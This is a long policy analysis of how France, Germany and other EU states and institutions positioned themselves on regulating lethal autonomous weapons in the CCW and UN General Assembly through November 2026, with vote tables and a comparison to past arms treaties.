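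Rubner defends the non-binding approach on the grounds that states are more likely to agree to a text they can depart from if circumstances change, and can build a treaty on it later if a ban proves necessary. Even without a treaty, he argues, the content may become part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. He adds that compliance does not seem to depend on legal form, since states have violated arms treaties while some non-binding agreements have had good effects.

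Rubner also argues that a treaty among willing states would affect countries that have the weapons no more than a moral appeal would. He was responding to the German Greens and the Left Party, who wanted those states to agree a binding ban, outside the CCW if necessary, and expected hesitant states to join over time. His example is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which had 110 parties in 2020, but the main makers and users of those weapons had not joined. In December 2021, Anews reported that diplomats still saw little use in dozens of countries banning weapons that none of them produced.

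This is a good reason to want to include the main producers, but it does not favour a declaration over a treaty. A declaration would not cover the United States and Russia either if they refused to join, and the declaration that ministers endorsed in 2019 did not need either country's consent. A treaty would at least bind the states that joined. Dahlmann and Dickow accept that a treaty outside the UN could influence norms more widely, even though it would initially have no legal effect on other states. Rubner and the German opposition disagree mainly about how strong that influence would be.

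The charge of delay also depends on whether a treaty was possible sooner. Within the CCW in 2018, it probably wasn't. PAX lists Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States among the states that thought it too early for any concrete measures, and any of them could have blocked negotiations. France and Germany could therefore have done little to delay a treaty there. They could have delayed one elsewhere, because a treaty among willing states needs a core group to start it, as the landmine and cluster munitions treaties had. The Franco-German proposal gave moderate governments a reason to stay in the CCW and work on something else. But by 2019 no such group had opened negotiations on autonomous weapons, so it is hard to say how long the proposal delayed a treaty, if at all.

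### What the 2017 choice cannot settle

A government might propose a declaration because it never wants to be bound or because it expects others to block a treaty, and the proposal alone does not show which. The word "premature" is also ambiguous, since it can be an honest judgment about the technology or a polite refusal.

Mediating between the camps and keeping the major powers in the talks are motives just as hard to separate. Any compromise in the CCW had to be acceptable to the United States and Russia, so both motives would lead to roughly the same text. For Germany, following France and mediating also meant supporting the same position, because the French proposal already lay between the camps. Franke's account allows for both motives, and nothing in the 2017 paper favors one over the other.

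France's later statement that a treaty was undesirable, and Maas's that a ban was the long-term goal, are more informative because each went beyond what the joint proposal required. Even so, both statements concerned a treaty that nobody was about to offer them. A better test would be a draft treaty with a clear scope, in a forum where no other state could block it. The UN General Assembly meets only the second condition. France voted there in 2024 for an Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Assemblée nationale records, but the resolution was not binding.

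## How had the French and German positions changed by November 2026?

In 2018 France did not want a binding instrument. On 22 October 2026 France and Germany were among 50 states that asked the CCW's review conference for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. But when the conference ended a month later, the Guardian named both governments among those resisting a binding law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The two governments had clearly changed their minds about what the rules should contain, but it is harder to establish how far their views on a treaty had changed.

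### From a declaration to two tiers

France took the first step in 2021, when it proposed that states renounce "fully" autonomous lethal weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. France's *Possible consensus recommendations*, a paper for the Group, defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that acts without human supervision or dependence on a chain of command. Such a weapon can set its own objectives, or change its programme or mission without anybody's approval. A partially autonomous weapon can identify and engage targets by itself, but only within a framework that commanders have set. The distinction goes back to France's independent Defence Ethics Committee, which published an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. France thought partially autonomous weapons could bring "important operational benefits".

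France and Germany made the same division in their joint outline of 2021. In their coalition agreement late that year, the parties forming Germany's new government rejected lethal weapons completely outside human control and promised to push for an international ban on them. The following August, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) asked the Group to seek consensus on what they called a two-tier approach. France (2024) and Germany (2024) each discussed this approach again in papers for the November 2024 meeting of the CCW's parties.

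| Text | What states would give up | What they would regulate | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2021 | Weapons that set their own objectives or change their mission without approval | Weapons that select and engage targets within limits set by commanders | A CCW framework of principles and measures, which each state applies itself |
| France and Germany, 2021 | Weapons completely outside a human chain of command and control | Other lethal weapons with autonomy, including limits on where and how long they operate | A CCW framework of unspecified legal status |
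| German coalition agreement, 2021 | Lethal weapons completely outside human control | No rules mentioned | An international ban, with no treaty named |
| Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, 2022 | Weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Other lethal weapons with autonomy, in more detail than before | Commitments that the Group would agree by consensus and states would apply nationally |
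| France, 2024 | Weapons "without any form of human subordination" | Other autonomous weapons, through national measures | A "possible operational and normative framework" |
| Germany, 2024 | Fully autonomous weapons | Weapons with autonomous functions | An "effective prohibition" and regulations within the CCW |

None of these texts proposes a new protocol. The seven-state paper uses the word "outlaw", but bases its argument on existing law. It argues that weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law are "de facto prohibited", and that weapons completely outside human control are unlawful because they cannot comply. It proposes that governments recognise this, promise not to develop or use such weapons, and carry out the promise at home, all of which they could do through a declaration.

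It was still a larger request than the one made in 2017. The eleven principles had not listed any weapon that states should give up. The second tier, as set out in the seven-state paper, would also require armies to test whether a weapon behaves predictably, limit the area and duration of its mission, and have a person approve any substantial change to that mission. They would have to investigate credible reports of violations and, where feasible, review a weapon's conduct after an attack.

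By 2024 the two governments differed in emphasis. France said that weapons outside the banned category did not need to be prohibited, and left their regulation to each state. Germany wrote more generally of international "prohibitions and regulations". Both insisted on the CCW as the forum. France argued that it was the only one where states could agree on measures that the likely developers of autonomous weapons would accept and therefore carry out.

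Germany held to this view even after it complained about the consensus rule. In December 2021 the CCW's Sixth Review Conference sent autonomous weapons back to the experts without a negotiating mandate, because Russia, the United States and others objected. Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, warned that technology might overtake the talks and regretted that some countries were abusing the rule to block change, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Three years later Germany called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the task.

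### What a ban on fully autonomous weapons would cost

The Harpy is a munition that hunts radars without anyone approving its individual strikes. It is a lethal autonomous weapon under the Group's characterization, but it may not count as a "fully" autonomous one.

The Harpy is only partially autonomous under the French definition of 2021, because a commander chooses the area and the type of target and the munition carries out its tasks within that framework. It does not set itself a new objective or rewrite its programme. A country could sign the French ban and keep its Harpies, as long as it reviewed and tested them and trained the people who launch them.

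The ban would apply to the Harpy only if it found no radar, switched to a passing supply convoy as a better target, and attacked without human approval. Commanders could not plan an operation around such a munition or be sure that it would spare their own troops. Few would want it, so they would lose almost nothing by giving it up.

A small change to the test, requiring a person to approve each strike, would make the Harpy illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The second prohibition would not cover a weapon that targets radars, such as the Harpy. Whether the first did would depend on how well its operators could foresee what it would hit.

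Germany's position is similarly open to interpretation. Shortly before the November conference, its defence ministry rejected weapons that use force without any human influence or control, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Atomkrieg aus Versehen*. The ministry added that the decision to use force must stay with people throughout a responsible chain of command. It did not say whether a person must approve every attack or whether one approval before launch is enough. If one approval is enough, the decision to launch a Harpy would meet Germany's requirement for human control. When the newspaper asked which weapons with autonomous functions the German armed forces use or are buying, the ministry named none.

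A ban on weapons that nobody wants can still be useful if somebody wants them later, but the second tier would matter more for weapons that armies already have. The limits on time and area in the Franco-German outline could force an army to give a Harpy a smaller search zone and a shorter flight. The size of these reductions is uncertain because the limits can vary with the situation. The outline also provides for a way to deactivate a weapon "unless technically not feasible", an exception that could cover a munition without a data link. If each state applies such rules for itself, as France proposed in 2024, each also decides how strict they are.

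### The consensus text of September 2026

In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's draft. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the number rose to more than 70 during the Group's session of 2 to 6 March 2026, after a group of African states and others joined. She does not list the states, so we cannot tell from her account whether France and Germany were among them.

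Every delegation still had to accept the draft. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella discusses this alongside a dispute from the preceding weeks between the American government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The government pressed the company to change them and designated it a supply-chain risk when it refused.

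Belgium warned in March against a "consensus spree" in which delegates kept deleting paragraphs until nobody objected. Delegates did much of that at the last session. On the evening of Friday 4 September the chair proposed stopping the clock, and delegates reached agreement early on Saturday. The text characterizes autonomous weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them, requires control and human judgment in their use to ensure compliance with that law, and includes measures on risk and accountability. The Group recommended that the review conference endorse these elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus what to do next.

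The following week, Brazil told the preparatory committee that the report's final version had dropped references to the weapons' reliability and predictability and to the traceability of their use, which had appeared in every earlier version, according to the United Nations transcript. The language on prohibitions was also weaker, no longer recognising that existing law forbids weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", though it also reported that a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules.

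France welcomed the text's confirmation of the two-tier approach, but listed limits on how far a system may modify the parameters of its own mission among the points still missing. Those limits are similar to the test France uses to distinguish fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones. The Group had agreed on two tiers without settling part of the boundary between them. This was not necessarily a problem for the United States, which welcomed the characterization and wanted a multi-year mandate to work on the rest.

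At the same committee, France sounded willing to negotiate but did not insist on it. According to the United Nations transcript, it asked in the general debate for a new mandate "to discuss a future instrument". The next day it said this "could be" a mandate for negotiations, acknowledged that others might disagree, and offered to help find a mandate everyone could accept. Germany spoke of "advancing and deepening" work on a meaningful instrument and called the September text an excellent result, given how many ways the process could have failed. Austria was much firmer. It wanted a negotiating mandate in November and said another round of deliberation would not resolve anything.

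France and Germany had also written a paper with Belgium and Singapore on the options for the next stage. Brazil objected that one option was merely to continue the existing talks. Panama was interested in the mention of Article 8, which allows a majority of states parties to convene a negotiating conference. Writing the paper did not commit the four governments to any of the options. Singapore thought a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

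### The review conference of November 2026

The call of 22 October went further than anything France or Germany had said in September. Bot Mutiny reports that the group behind it, led by Ireland, wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft of a binding protocol that year. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, also lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. But Bot Mutiny does not make clear whether all 50 had endorsed the details of the 2027 plan, which closely resembles a proposal that only seven states, including Ireland, took to the conference.

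On 12 November the Bundestag rejected a Left Party motion that would have committed Germany to a binding protocol with specific prohibitions, according to Berliner Zeitung. A governing majority may vote down an opposition motion for reasons unrelated to its content, so the vote is weak evidence of what the government would have accepted in Geneva. In October, taz's *Warum es einen internationalen Stopp für KI-Waffensysteme braucht* had described Germany as conspicuously quiet about regulating autonomous weapons compared with Austria.

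Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama came to the conference wanting to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. The conference's Swiss president proposed two years for a binding protocol. The United States offered five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, arguing that existing law was sufficient. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that France, Germany and Britain wanted to negotiate an instrument whose legal status would remain open. France and Germany had written the options paper with Belgium, but they did not join the seven-state proposal.

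Russia blocked the agenda on Monday 16 November by demanding that observers, including the European Union, speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK reports that no other state supported the demand, but under the consensus rule one state's objection was enough. Delegates continued informally. The dispute also prevented them from reviewing how states were applying the CCW's existing protocols, which is the purpose of the five-yearly conference.

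*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) closely records how the mandate's wording changed from draft to draft, though its judgments are partisan because Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported the two-year plan for a binding protocol, while about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, and the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

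On Friday a new draft suggested a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. That night the supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then gave up the presumption too. At about two in the morning the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions that would let him accept any negotiations. By half past three the word and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

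The conference ended on Saturday 21 November. Its mandate gives the Group of Governmental Experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and recommend its legal status. The parties will then decide. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

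Observers disagree about how to divide the blame. Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible for the result. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates had at least been looking for a text everyone could accept, while Russia had been filibustering. In ZDFheute's *Killerroboter*, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, says that Russia is always cast as the villain but that some others, whom he does not name, hide behind it.

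### How firmly did France and Germany want a treaty?

Meyer's remark could apply to any government that supports a treaty in public and counts on Russia to stop it. There is no direct evidence that France or Germany did this, but both made clear that they would settle for something other than a treaty.

Germany explained its position most fully. The Foreign Office told the technology site heise online that it was ready to join negotiations on a binding CCW protocol capable of winning consensus, according to a repost, HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. The ministry did not rule out supporting a different mandate if everyone could accept it, and it considered the deadline at the end of 2028 important. ZDFheute reports that the government spoke in favour of a binding treaty before the conference, but that during the week its delegation told the others it would accept less to avoid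 blocking consensus. That can make a compromise easier to reach, but it also gives opponents of a treaty less reason to make concessions.

No comparable French statement from the conference is available. Much of the bargaining was informal and private, so the September transcripts remain the best record of France's own words. On the last scheduled day, France was seeking support for a hybrid of binding and non-binding provisions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. One of Friday night's drafts fits that description, though Løvold does not say who wrote it. Switzerland had said in September that its own goal was a binding instrument, and then that it was open to the same combination.

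The Guardian's account of the outcome is less favourable to both governments, listing France and Germany with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among countries that resisted a binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the same article, gives the same list and describes these countries as developers of AI weapons. But the Guardian article also says that European and NATO states had expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. ZDFheute reports that the United States, Britain, Israel and Belarus had reservations about a binding treaty, and contrasts Germany with them.

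These reports are easier to reconcile if both governments would have joined a binding protocol that all the parties accepted, but would not insist on one. Their proposal to leave the legal status open was weaker than the seven-state plan, and a reporter comparing the two could reasonably describe it as resistance. But it was also more than France had been prepared to consider in 2018. A hybrid would contain some binding provisions, and France was now asking other states to support it.

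France's earlier uncertainty about the scope of a treaty may explain part of the change. France began to speak of negotiations after the Group had agreed on a characterization, as we would expect of a government that had wanted the subject defined first. But by then a treaty looked less demanding, because the September text had lost much of its language on prohibitions and left room for a narrow definition of what to ban. France could also expect Russia to refuse, so supporting negotiations carried little risk.

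Article 8 would have been a more demanding test, because Russia could not have stopped a majority from using it. France and Germany had helped write the paper that mentioned it, but neither took it up when they spoke about autonomous weapons at the preparatory committee. They kept seeking a mandate that every party would accept, which in November gave Russia the power to remove the word "negotiate".

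## Do EU governments and institutions share one position?

EU governments and institutions do not share one position. In November 2026, Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among seven states that wanted to open treaty negotiations at once (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), while France and Germany were willing to leave the legal form open. Poland had abstained on much milder texts in the UN General Assembly in the two previous years. The European Parliament has asked for a ban since 2014 but has no say over how these governments vote.

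### What the General Assembly voted on

The UN General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, on a proposal from Austria, and has returned to the subject every year since. Delegations vote twice, first in the First Committee and some weeks later in the full Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations on disarmament, so a yes vote does not oblige a government to do anything. The Assembly also cannot start negotiations in the CCW, but it has gradually asked for more.

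| Vote | Result (yes, no, abstaining) | The 27 EU members | What the Assembly asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | None against or abstaining | A report on governments' views |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | 22 yes, 5 abstaining | Two days of consultations in New York |
| First Committee, 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 26 yes, 1 abstaining | Completion of the Group's text, with later negotiation in view |
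| First Committee, 2026 | 163 yes, 5 no | None against | Negotiations on an instrument |

The first text was cautious enough for the United States to support. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the American delegate still rejected any process that might compete with the Group in Geneva. Russia voted no, partly because it also wanted the subject to stay with the Group.

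EU members split over the 2024 UN General Assembly resolution that called the consultations in New York, which were open to every UN member. Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few highly militarised states had forced the sponsors to narrow the text. Even so, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained, as did Ukraine. The other 22 EU members voted yes, along with the United States, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

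In 2025 the sponsors called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). They did not ask for more consultations. This time the United States voted no. Poland was the only EU member that did not vote yes, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

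Anews reports that the ICRC described the 2026 resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. It does not list the states that abstained, so it is unclear whether Poland has changed its position.

Some of the rise from 156 to 163 may reflect higher attendance rather than growing support. When the full Assembly voted on the 2025 text that December, 164 states were in favour, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

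### Where the 27 differ

A government can show more support for the resolution by co-sponsoring it as well as voting for it. Co-sponsorship shows the differences among EU members more clearly than the votes do. The table shows how they voted in the full Assembly in 2024 and in the First Committee in 2025, the two votes with a country-by-country record.

| EU members | 2024 | 2025 | Years as co-sponsor, 2023 to 2025 |
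|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Malta | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Croatia, Cyprus | Yes | Yes | 2023 and 2024 |
| Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Slovenia | Yes | Yes | 2023 |
| Finland, France, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden | Yes | Yes | None |
| Estonia | Abstained | Yes | None |
| Latvia, Lithuania, Romania | Abstained | Yes, but abstained on the paragraph about negotiation | None |
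| Poland | Abstained | Abstained | None |

Fifteen EU members co-sponsored the first resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). Six co-sponsored the 2024 resolution and four the 2025 one. Germany and the Netherlands were among the nine that stopped co-sponsoring in 2024, when the sponsors added consultations in New York. They may have disliked having a second forum, since both wanted to keep the work in the CCW, but they still voted for the resolution.

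**Some EU states lead the call for a treaty.** Austria supported a ban before any other current EU member and drafted the UN General Assembly's resolutions. In April 2024 it hosted a conference in Vienna on regulating the weapons, with delegates from more than 140 states. Belgium came to this position later. Its government backed the Franco-German declaration in 2017, but its parliament called for a ban in 2018, and by 2026 the government was asking for a treaty alongside Austria and Ireland. Malta has co-sponsored the resolutions as often as these three but did not join their proposal in Geneva.

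All four EU members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) were among the six co-sponsors in 2024. A government outside the alliance does not have to consider whether a treaty would complicate joint operations with American forces. But Belgium, a NATO member, has asked for a treaty, so membership can explain only part of the difference.

France, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland and Sweden hold a middle position. They voted exactly as Austria did in 2024 and 2025, including on the separate paragraphs of the 2025 resolution, but their statements in Geneva differed from Austria's. All but Denmark signed the 2022 paper on the two-tier approach, which did not ask for a treaty. The evidence for placing Denmark in this group is thinner, namely its single year as a co-sponsor and its votes since.

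This group's position has changed over time. In 2017, Finland and Sweden argued that national weapons reviews were the best way to deal with the problem. In 2025, both voted for a paragraph that anticipated negotiations, as did France and Germany, while Japan and South Korea abstained on it. The Guardian grouped France, Germany, Japan and South Korea together in November 2026 as opponents of a binding law. The 2025 vote suggests that France and Germany were more willing to negotiate than the other two, but this is weak evidence because the paragraph mentioned only an "instrument" and could have led to a declaration.

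The five states that abstained in 2024 are all NATO members that border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine. But Finland, which has the EU's longest border with Russia, voted yes both times, as did Hungary and Slovakia, which border Ukraine.

The five were not simply following the United States, which voted yes in 2024, when they abstained, and no in 2025, when four of them switched to yes. They may have objected to the forum, because the 2024 text created talks outside the CCW and the 2025 text did not. This explanation fits Estonia fairly well, since Estonia supported every part of the 2025 text that went to a separate vote.

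Latvia, Lithuania and Romania evidently had a further objection, since they abstained on the call to finish the Group's work with a view to negotiation even though that work was taking place in the CCW. They and Poland also abstained on what appears to be the paragraph noting Secretary-General António Guterres's calls for talks on "a legally binding instrument". The text the UN General Assembly adopted includes those words.

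Poland voted for the paragraph on future negotiation but abstained on the resolution as a whole. It may have been willing to accept talks on some kind of instrument but not to endorse a binding one. That would fit its conduct in the Group, where in 2023 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in submitting draft articles based on existing humanitarian law.

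None of this explains why these governments were reserved. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) notes that many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained have invested heavily in military AI. Its list includes China, Israel, Russia and Türkiye, but it does not single out the five EU members. The war in Ukraine gives the five an obvious reason to avoid committing themselves. That does not settle the question, because Ukraine itself was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to in November 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which cites the Guardian.

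The 27 EU governments agree more easily on texts that require less of them. All of them voted in the First Committee in 2025 for a resolution on military AI in general, which provided for informal exchanges between governments in Geneva. That December, France voted against another resolution, in which the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI (United Nations records describe both texts). France had already promised in 2022, with Britain and the United States, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it apparently did not want the Assembly to demand this.

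### What Parliament asked for and what the EU said in Geneva

The European Parliament took its position before most governments had one. On 27 February 2014, it voted 534 to 49 for a resolution on armed drones that called on the member states and the EU's foreign policy chief to ban the development, production and use of weapons that can strike without human intervention. The CCW held its first expert meeting on the subject three months later.

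On 12 September 2018, Parliament passed a resolution on autonomous weapons alone, by 566 votes to 47. Parliament wanted governments to agree on a common position before the CCW's parties met that November, and to work towards negotiations on a legally binding instrument prohibiting the weapons. It also called for "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. In January 2021, Parliament repeated its call for a ban in another resolution and asked for an EU strategy to achieve it. That resolution passed by only 364 votes to 274, but it dealt with many civilian and military uses of AI, so the smaller majority does not show that support for the ban had fallen.

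The ban Parliament called for in 2018 was narrower than it sounds. Parliament stated that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons, so it was asking governments to forgo a future weapon. It also excluded systems built to defend troops or civilians against fast threats such as incoming missiles. France and Germany viewed the weapons in much the same way at the time but rejected a treaty. Parliament and these two governments therefore disagreed more about legal form than about which existing weapons armies should give up.

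The EU also speaks in Geneva as an observer, using statements that diplomats from all the member states agree on beforehand. In 2018 it said that humans should make the decisions on the use of lethal force, exert sufficient control over the weapons they use, and remain accountable for decisions over life and death. It added that humanitarian law applies to every weapon. Later statements also supported the two-tier approach.

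The common position on human control was close to Parliament's, but used "sufficient" in place of "meaningful". Neither word has an agreed legal definition, so we can infer little from the change of adjective alone. The larger difference is that Parliament called on governments to negotiate a prohibition, while the 2018 statements did not say what governments should do about the principle. They resembled the joint Franco-German statements of that year. Austria could agree to this wording because it was accurate, though incomplete, and a government that opposed a treaty could agree to it as well.

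The common statements therefore show only what every member state would accept. They are not evidence that Europe as a whole wants a treaty, though some member states may want one even if the statements don't mention it.

Two academic studies describe member states that disagreed about regulation and a Parliament that wanted a ban. Esther Barbé and Diego Badell's *The European Union and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020) is a chapter in a book about challenges to EU foreign policy from inside and outside the Union. Badell and Lewin Schmitt's *Contested Views?* (2022) traces European positions on the weapons. There were no Assembly votes to count yet, so both studies relied on what governments and institutions said and wrote.

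Statements are good evidence of how governments justify a position, which a roll call does not record. They are less useful for governments that seldom speak, and a government can sound agreeable in one without choosing a position. In the later votes, all 27 governments had to choose. The results confirm the division that the two studies describe, but also show a split between Poland and most of the others that would be hard to see in a common EU statement.

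### Why the differences last

The EU's treaties allow its members to disagree about weapons. Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments decide for themselves which weapons to buy and what rules to set for their use. The EU cannot pass laws in foreign and security policy, and the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, excludes military uses.

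The Council, where ministers from the member states meet, can still adopt a common position, which governments must then follow in their national policies and uphold at international meetings. The split vote of 2024 suggests that no such position covered the resolution. Even if one had, the other members could have done little more than complain about a government that ignored it, because the EU's Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction in this field.

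A common EU position normally needs unanimity. The Treaty on European Union permits majority votes on a few foreign policy questions, but never on decisions with military or defence implications. Poland can therefore block a common position on autonomous weapons, just as Russia can block a decision in the CCW.

The one way around a reluctant member state is for it to abstain under Article 31 and declare that it will not apply the decision, while accepting that the decision commits the EU. This fails only if the states making such a declaration amount to at least a third of the members and a third of the EU's population. The five that abstained in New York in 2024 are well short of the nine that make up a third of the members, so they could have used this procedure and let the other 22 speak for the EU in favour of a treaty. But France and Germany would also have had to agree, and even in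 November 2026 they did not insist on a treaty.

Parliament has the least say in foreign policy. The EU's foreign policy chief must consult it on the main choices and see that its views are "duly taken into consideration", but governments don't have to follow them. Parliament votes on the EU's laws and budget, but its resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations, much like those of the UN General Assembly.

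The European Parliament had more influence over funding. Parliament and the Council had to agree on the rules of the European Defence Fund, because these were ordinary EU legislation based on the Union's powers over industry and research. The 2021 regulation keeps the wording that negotiators had agreed in 2019, which excludes from funding autonomous weapons that strike people without "meaningful human control", so Parliament's preferred phrase became binding law.

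The rule covers very little beyond the fund itself. It does not stop a government from developing the same weapon with its own money, and it still allows EU spending on early warning and defensive countermeasures. A munition like the Harpy, which attacks radars, would probably fall outside an exclusion written for strikes against people. Governments accepted a condition on a shared budget, which is much easier than accepting a limit on their own arsenals.

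### Whose consent a commitment needs

"Would Europe accept a binding limit?" has a different answer depending on who would make the promise.

Only states can join the CCW, so the EU could not accept a protocol on its members' behalf. Each of the 27 would decide on ratification under its own constitution. France and Germany could join without Poland, and Austria could join without France or Germany. But if the parties kept to consensus, any of these countries could block the text before it was adopted, because each is a party to the convention. The European Parliament would have no vote at any stage.

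The EU can adopt a common position only if no member state objects. A declaration among willing governments, like the one in 2019, needs only the agreement of those that sign it and represents only their views. Reports that "Europe" supports or opposes a treaty usually leave unclear whether this is a common EU position or the view of a group of governments.

Most EU rules for AI companies concern the internal market, where a law needs the agreement of Parliament and of at least 55 percent of member states in the Council, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A government that could veto an EU position on autonomous weapons can therefore be outvoted on a law about commercial AI models, and would then have to apply it.

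## When have European states accepted binding arms limits, and when have they refused or left?

Since the Cold War ended, France and Germany have joined nearly every new arms treaty open to all states, though both reject the treaty banning nuclear weapons. They belong to the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of. Five other EU members have left the landmine convention, and one of them, Lithuania, had already left the cluster munitions convention. A general dislike of arms treaties therefore cannot explain why France and Germany were slow to support one on autonomous weapons.

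### The rule for choosing cases

Picking treaties by hand could easily make European governments look better or worse than they are, so the table follows a fixed rule. From the arms agreements listed in the SIPRI yearbook (2023), it includes each treaty that is open to all states and restricts a particular kind of weapon or the arms trade, if France or Germany joined it, or first had the chance to join, after 1990.

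The table leaves out other CCW texts that meet this rule, so that one convention does not fill it: the original convention, which Germany ratified only in 1992, the stricter 1996 rules on mines, and the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war. France and Germany accepted them all, so leaving them out does not hide a refusal. The rule leans slightly towards acceptance. It includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty only because France joined in 1992, and it omits the 1970s treaties on seabed weapons and environmental warfare, which France has never joined.

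| Treaty | France and Germany | EU members that belong, November 2026 | What the two gave up, or would have | United States, Russia and China | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | West Germany joined in 1975, France in 1992 | All 27 | Germany: the option of nuclear weapons. France: very little | All bound | Inspections in states without nuclear weapons |
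| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Germany joined in 1994, France in 1995 | All 27 | The option of a chemical arsenal | All bound since 1997 | Declarations and inspections |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Germany joined in 1997, France in 1998 | All 27 | A weapon on which no army relied | All bound | None |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Both ratified in 1998 | All 27 | France: nuclear test explosions. Germany: nothing | None has a ratification in place | A network of sensors, with inspections once the treaty is in force |
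| Landmine convention, 1997 | Both joined in 1998 | 22 | Existing mines | None bound | National reports |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Both joined in 2009 | 19 | Older stocks, but not some newer shells | None bound | National reports |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Both joined in 2014 | All 27 | Little beyond what EU rules already required | Only China, since 2020 | National reports |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Both refused | Austria, Ireland and Malta | France: its nuclear arsenal. Germany: its part in NATO's nuclear planning | None bound | Inspections, with details on disarmament left for later |

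Germany gave up the most under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could have built nuclear weapons, but promised not to and let inspectors check that it kept the promise. It did so under American protection, in a treaty that also bound the Soviet Union.

The same treaty required France to give up almost nothing, because it allows countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their arsenals. France still stayed out for 24 years. It told the United Nations in 1968 that it would not sign but would behave like the states that did. Fifty years later it took a similar position on autonomous weapons, opposing a treaty even though its own definition of the weapons covered nothing in service.

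France accepted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after finishing a last series of nuclear tests in the Pacific in January 1996. It then closed the test site and relied on simulation. This was a real sacrifice, but France made it when it least needed further tests. The treaty has still not entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, but France has kept its own.

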